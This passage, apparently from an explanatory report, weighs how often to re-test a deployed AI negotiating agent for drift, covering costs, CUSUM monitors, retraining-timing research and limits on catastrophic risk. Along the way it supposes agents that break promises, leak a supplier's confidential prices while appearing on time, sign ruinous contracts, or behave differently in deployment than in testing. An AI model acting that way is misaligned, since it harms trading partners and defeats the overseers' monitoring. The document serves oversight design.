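A stable ranking can hide drift, because an agent can keep its rank while every agent becomes less cooperative. Ndzomga recommends reserving full runs for the initial evaluation, drift monitoring and major jumps in capability. The manufacturer could still compare results on the same subset of games in March and October, but it would learn nothing about the games it left out. With a smaller sample, it would also detect only larger changes.

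Plomecka and colleagues play fewer matches between models whose order is already clear, which cut their costs by 62% compared with playing the maximum number of matches for every pair. When new models arrived, they kept $367,000 worth of old results for unchanged models and spent only $11,700 on further matches between existing ones. Reusing results makes sense for models with fixed weights, but if a vendor had silently changed a model, the old results would partly hide the change.

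### Combining a cheap monitor with full tests

A monitor can reduce the number of full tests the manufacturer needs. If it promptly catches three quarters of harmful changes, only a quarter are left for the scheduled tests to find, so the best interval between tests doubles to 188 days. The combined cost of the scheduled tests and the changes they find late falls from $15,500 to about $7,700. The monitor is worth having only if its own costs, including false alarms and delays, are below about $7,700 a year.

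Suppose the manufacturer uses a CUSUM tuned to detect a rise in broken promises from 10% to 30%, with an alarm when the statistic reaches ln 1000, and re-tests the agent after every alarm. If the manufacturer learns right away whether the agent kept each promise, the alarm comes about 45 promises, or 16 days, after such a rise. By then, the rise has cost about $9,000. On average, the monitor raises at most one false alarm per 1,000 promises, or one a year.

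| Yearly cost with the monitor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Scheduled tests and the changes they find late | $7,700 |
| Losses before the monitor's correct alarms | $2,000 |
| Re-tests after correct alarms | $450 |
| Re-tests after false alarms | Up to $2,000 |
| Total | About $12,200 |

Before running costs, the monitor saves about $3,300 a year. Two more false alarms a year would cost $4,000, more than it saves. If the manufacturer doesn't find out for four months whether the agent kept a promise, the monitor will usually detect drift later than a test every 94 days would. The monitor would then need a faster signal, such as a judge's assessment of the agent's messages.

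Identity checks are faster and cost little to run, but most of the changes they detect may be harmless. At the observed rate of just under one suspected change per endpoint per year, repeating a $2,000 test after each alarm would cost about $1,700 a year. That is affordable, but repeating a $50,000 revalidation study after each alarm would not be.

The changes that a monitor misses may also be the expensive ones. A log of late orders would miss an agent that delivers on time but reveals a supplier's confidential prices to its competitors. The manufacturer should estimate r and L for the changes its monitor can't detect, instead of assuming that they resemble the changes it can.

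### Lessons from research on retraining

Machine-learning researchers have studied the similar question of when to retrain a predictive model whose data is changing. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) compare the cost of retraining with the "staleness cost", the loss from continuing to use an old model. They estimate the staleness cost by measuring the model's errors on new data, giving more weight to cases similar to those it currently has to predict, and subtracting the same measure for its training data. If a model of house prices has become inaccurate only for apartments, its staleness cost is low for a firm whose customers ask about mansions.

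The CARA algorithm has three versions. One retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the staleness cost accumulated since the last retraining does, and the third at fixed intervals. All three set their threshold or interval by minimizing the total cost on past data.

On a dataset of Australian electricity prices, the drift detector ADWIN retrained the model 20 times on average, while CARA's simple threshold and the best schedule in hindsight both retrained it about 2.4 times. CARA's total cost was 8% above that of the best schedule, and ADWIN's was 286% above. On flight delays, ADWIN retrained slightly less often than CARA but had a much higher cost, so its timing must have been worse. Retraining at fixed intervals did as well as using thresholds on flight delays but much worse on electricity prices.

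The comparison favors CARA because the total cost includes the same staleness measure that CARA minimizes. ADWIN was more accurate on all three real datasets, including 72% against CARA's 68% on electricity prices. The study therefore shows that CARA saves retraining costs, but not that it predicts more accurately.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, measure performance by actual prediction errors. They minimize

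α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period)

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Their method, UPF, uses the records of a few earlier models to forecast how accurate the current model and possible new ones will be in each future period. It then compares the total cost of retraining now with that of waiting. Because the forecasts are uncertain, it compares the 95th percentile of each cost instead of the average, and retrains if that figure is lower for retraining.

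The researchers tested UPF on five real datasets (electricity prices, flight delays, online reviews, game reviews and wildlife photos) and two artificial ones. Across a range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest total cost on six of the seven, though its lead on online reviews was tiny. CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays.

Regol and colleagues conclude that drift detectors trigger far too many retrainings when retraining is expensive, but their electricity results show that a detector can also trigger too few. ADWIN doesn't take cost into account, so it triggered about one retraining per run whatever the cost. The best schedule in hindsight had no retrainings when the cost was high (α = 0.9) and an average of 5.6 when it was low (α = 0.1). UPF averaged 0.1 retrainings at the high cost and 2.5 at the low cost, so it adjusted in the right direction but retrained too rarely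 at the low cost.

Whether an alarm justifies a re-test depends on how much the re-test costs. The same alarm may justify repeating a $2,000 game but not a $50,000 study. Changing the detector's significance level doesn't solve this, because nobody knows in advance which level suits a given cost.

The numbers of retrainings don't carry over to re-testing. Retraining can improve a model even if nobody looks at the results, but a re-test only provides information, so it can't save anything unless the manufacturer responds. A good result is also useful, because it shows that the agent was still behaving well on that date and the next test can wait.

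The methods also need data that the manufacturer may not have. CARA estimates staleness from new cases with known outcomes, which a revalidation study has to pay to collect. UPF learns from several earlier models tested in several periods. A manufacturer with many versions and years of records could try something similar, but one with a single agent and two test dates would do better to use the simple formula and check how much the result depends on r and L.

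### Catastrophic and irreversible losses

The formula minimizes the average cost, which is reasonable for losses that a firm can absorb many times. People disagree about whether it is also reasonable for losses that could bankrupt the firm or can't be undone.

Those who favor the average-cost rule can include such losses by multiplying the size of each loss by its probability. Suppose a dangerous change happens once in 100 years on average, and each year it goes unnoticed carries a 20% chance of a $100 million disaster. L is then $20 million a year and rL is $200,000. With a $2,000 test, the best interval between tests is 52 days. The rule therefore accounts for rare disasters, and it keeps the firm from spending money on tests when that money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

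One objection is that an average includes savings that a bankrupt firm will never receive. Another is that the firm may count only its own losses. A firm worth $20 million can't lose more than that, so its own calculation gives a re-testing interval of about 115 days, and other people bear the remaining $80 million. The probabilities are also least reliable for events that have never happened, so the calculation may look much more precise than it is.

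The alternative is to set a ceiling on the probability of disaster and test often enough to stay below it. With the same figures, testing every 52 days leaves about a 1 in 7,000 chance of disaster per year. A ceiling of 1 in 20,000 would require testing every 18 days, which would cost about $40,000 a year. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, has the deployer declare a ceiling on harm and a minimum success rate in advance, then compare both with statistical bounds. If the evidence is inconclusive, the deployer names what further evidence would settle the question.

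Defenders of the average-cost rule can reply that a ceiling also implicitly puts a price on disaster. Testing every 18 days minimizes the average cost only if the disaster counts as an $800 million loss instead of $100 million. A firm that considers ruin eight times as bad as its dollar cost could put that weight into the formula and get the same schedule. A ceiling also depends on the same uncertain probabilities as the average-cost rule, and someone has to choose it.

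The case for a ceiling is stronger when other people would bear the loss, because they can agree on a limit without relying on the firm's valuation. The manufacturer can calculate one re-testing interval from the average cost and another from the ceiling, and use the shorter one. The average-cost interval will usually be shorter for late orders, while the ceiling interval may be shorter for an agent that can commit all the company's money.

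Neither schedule prevents damage that happens before the next test. If a changed agent could sign a ruinous contract on its first day, a test every 18 days would usually come too late. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that monitoring can't replace pre-deployment evidence in high-stakes uses, because learning from real consequences only shifts the risk to someone else. The manufacturer would have to test each new version before using it and limit what the agent can sign without approval.

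To show with 95% confidence that the agent breaks a written contract in less than 0.1% of cases, the manufacturer also needs about 3,000 independent test cases with no breaches. At the prices of the bargaining and coin games, these would cost between $1,700 and $6,900, which is little compared with the loss from a ruinous contract. The result would apply to real contracts only if the agent behaves the same in deployment as in the test.
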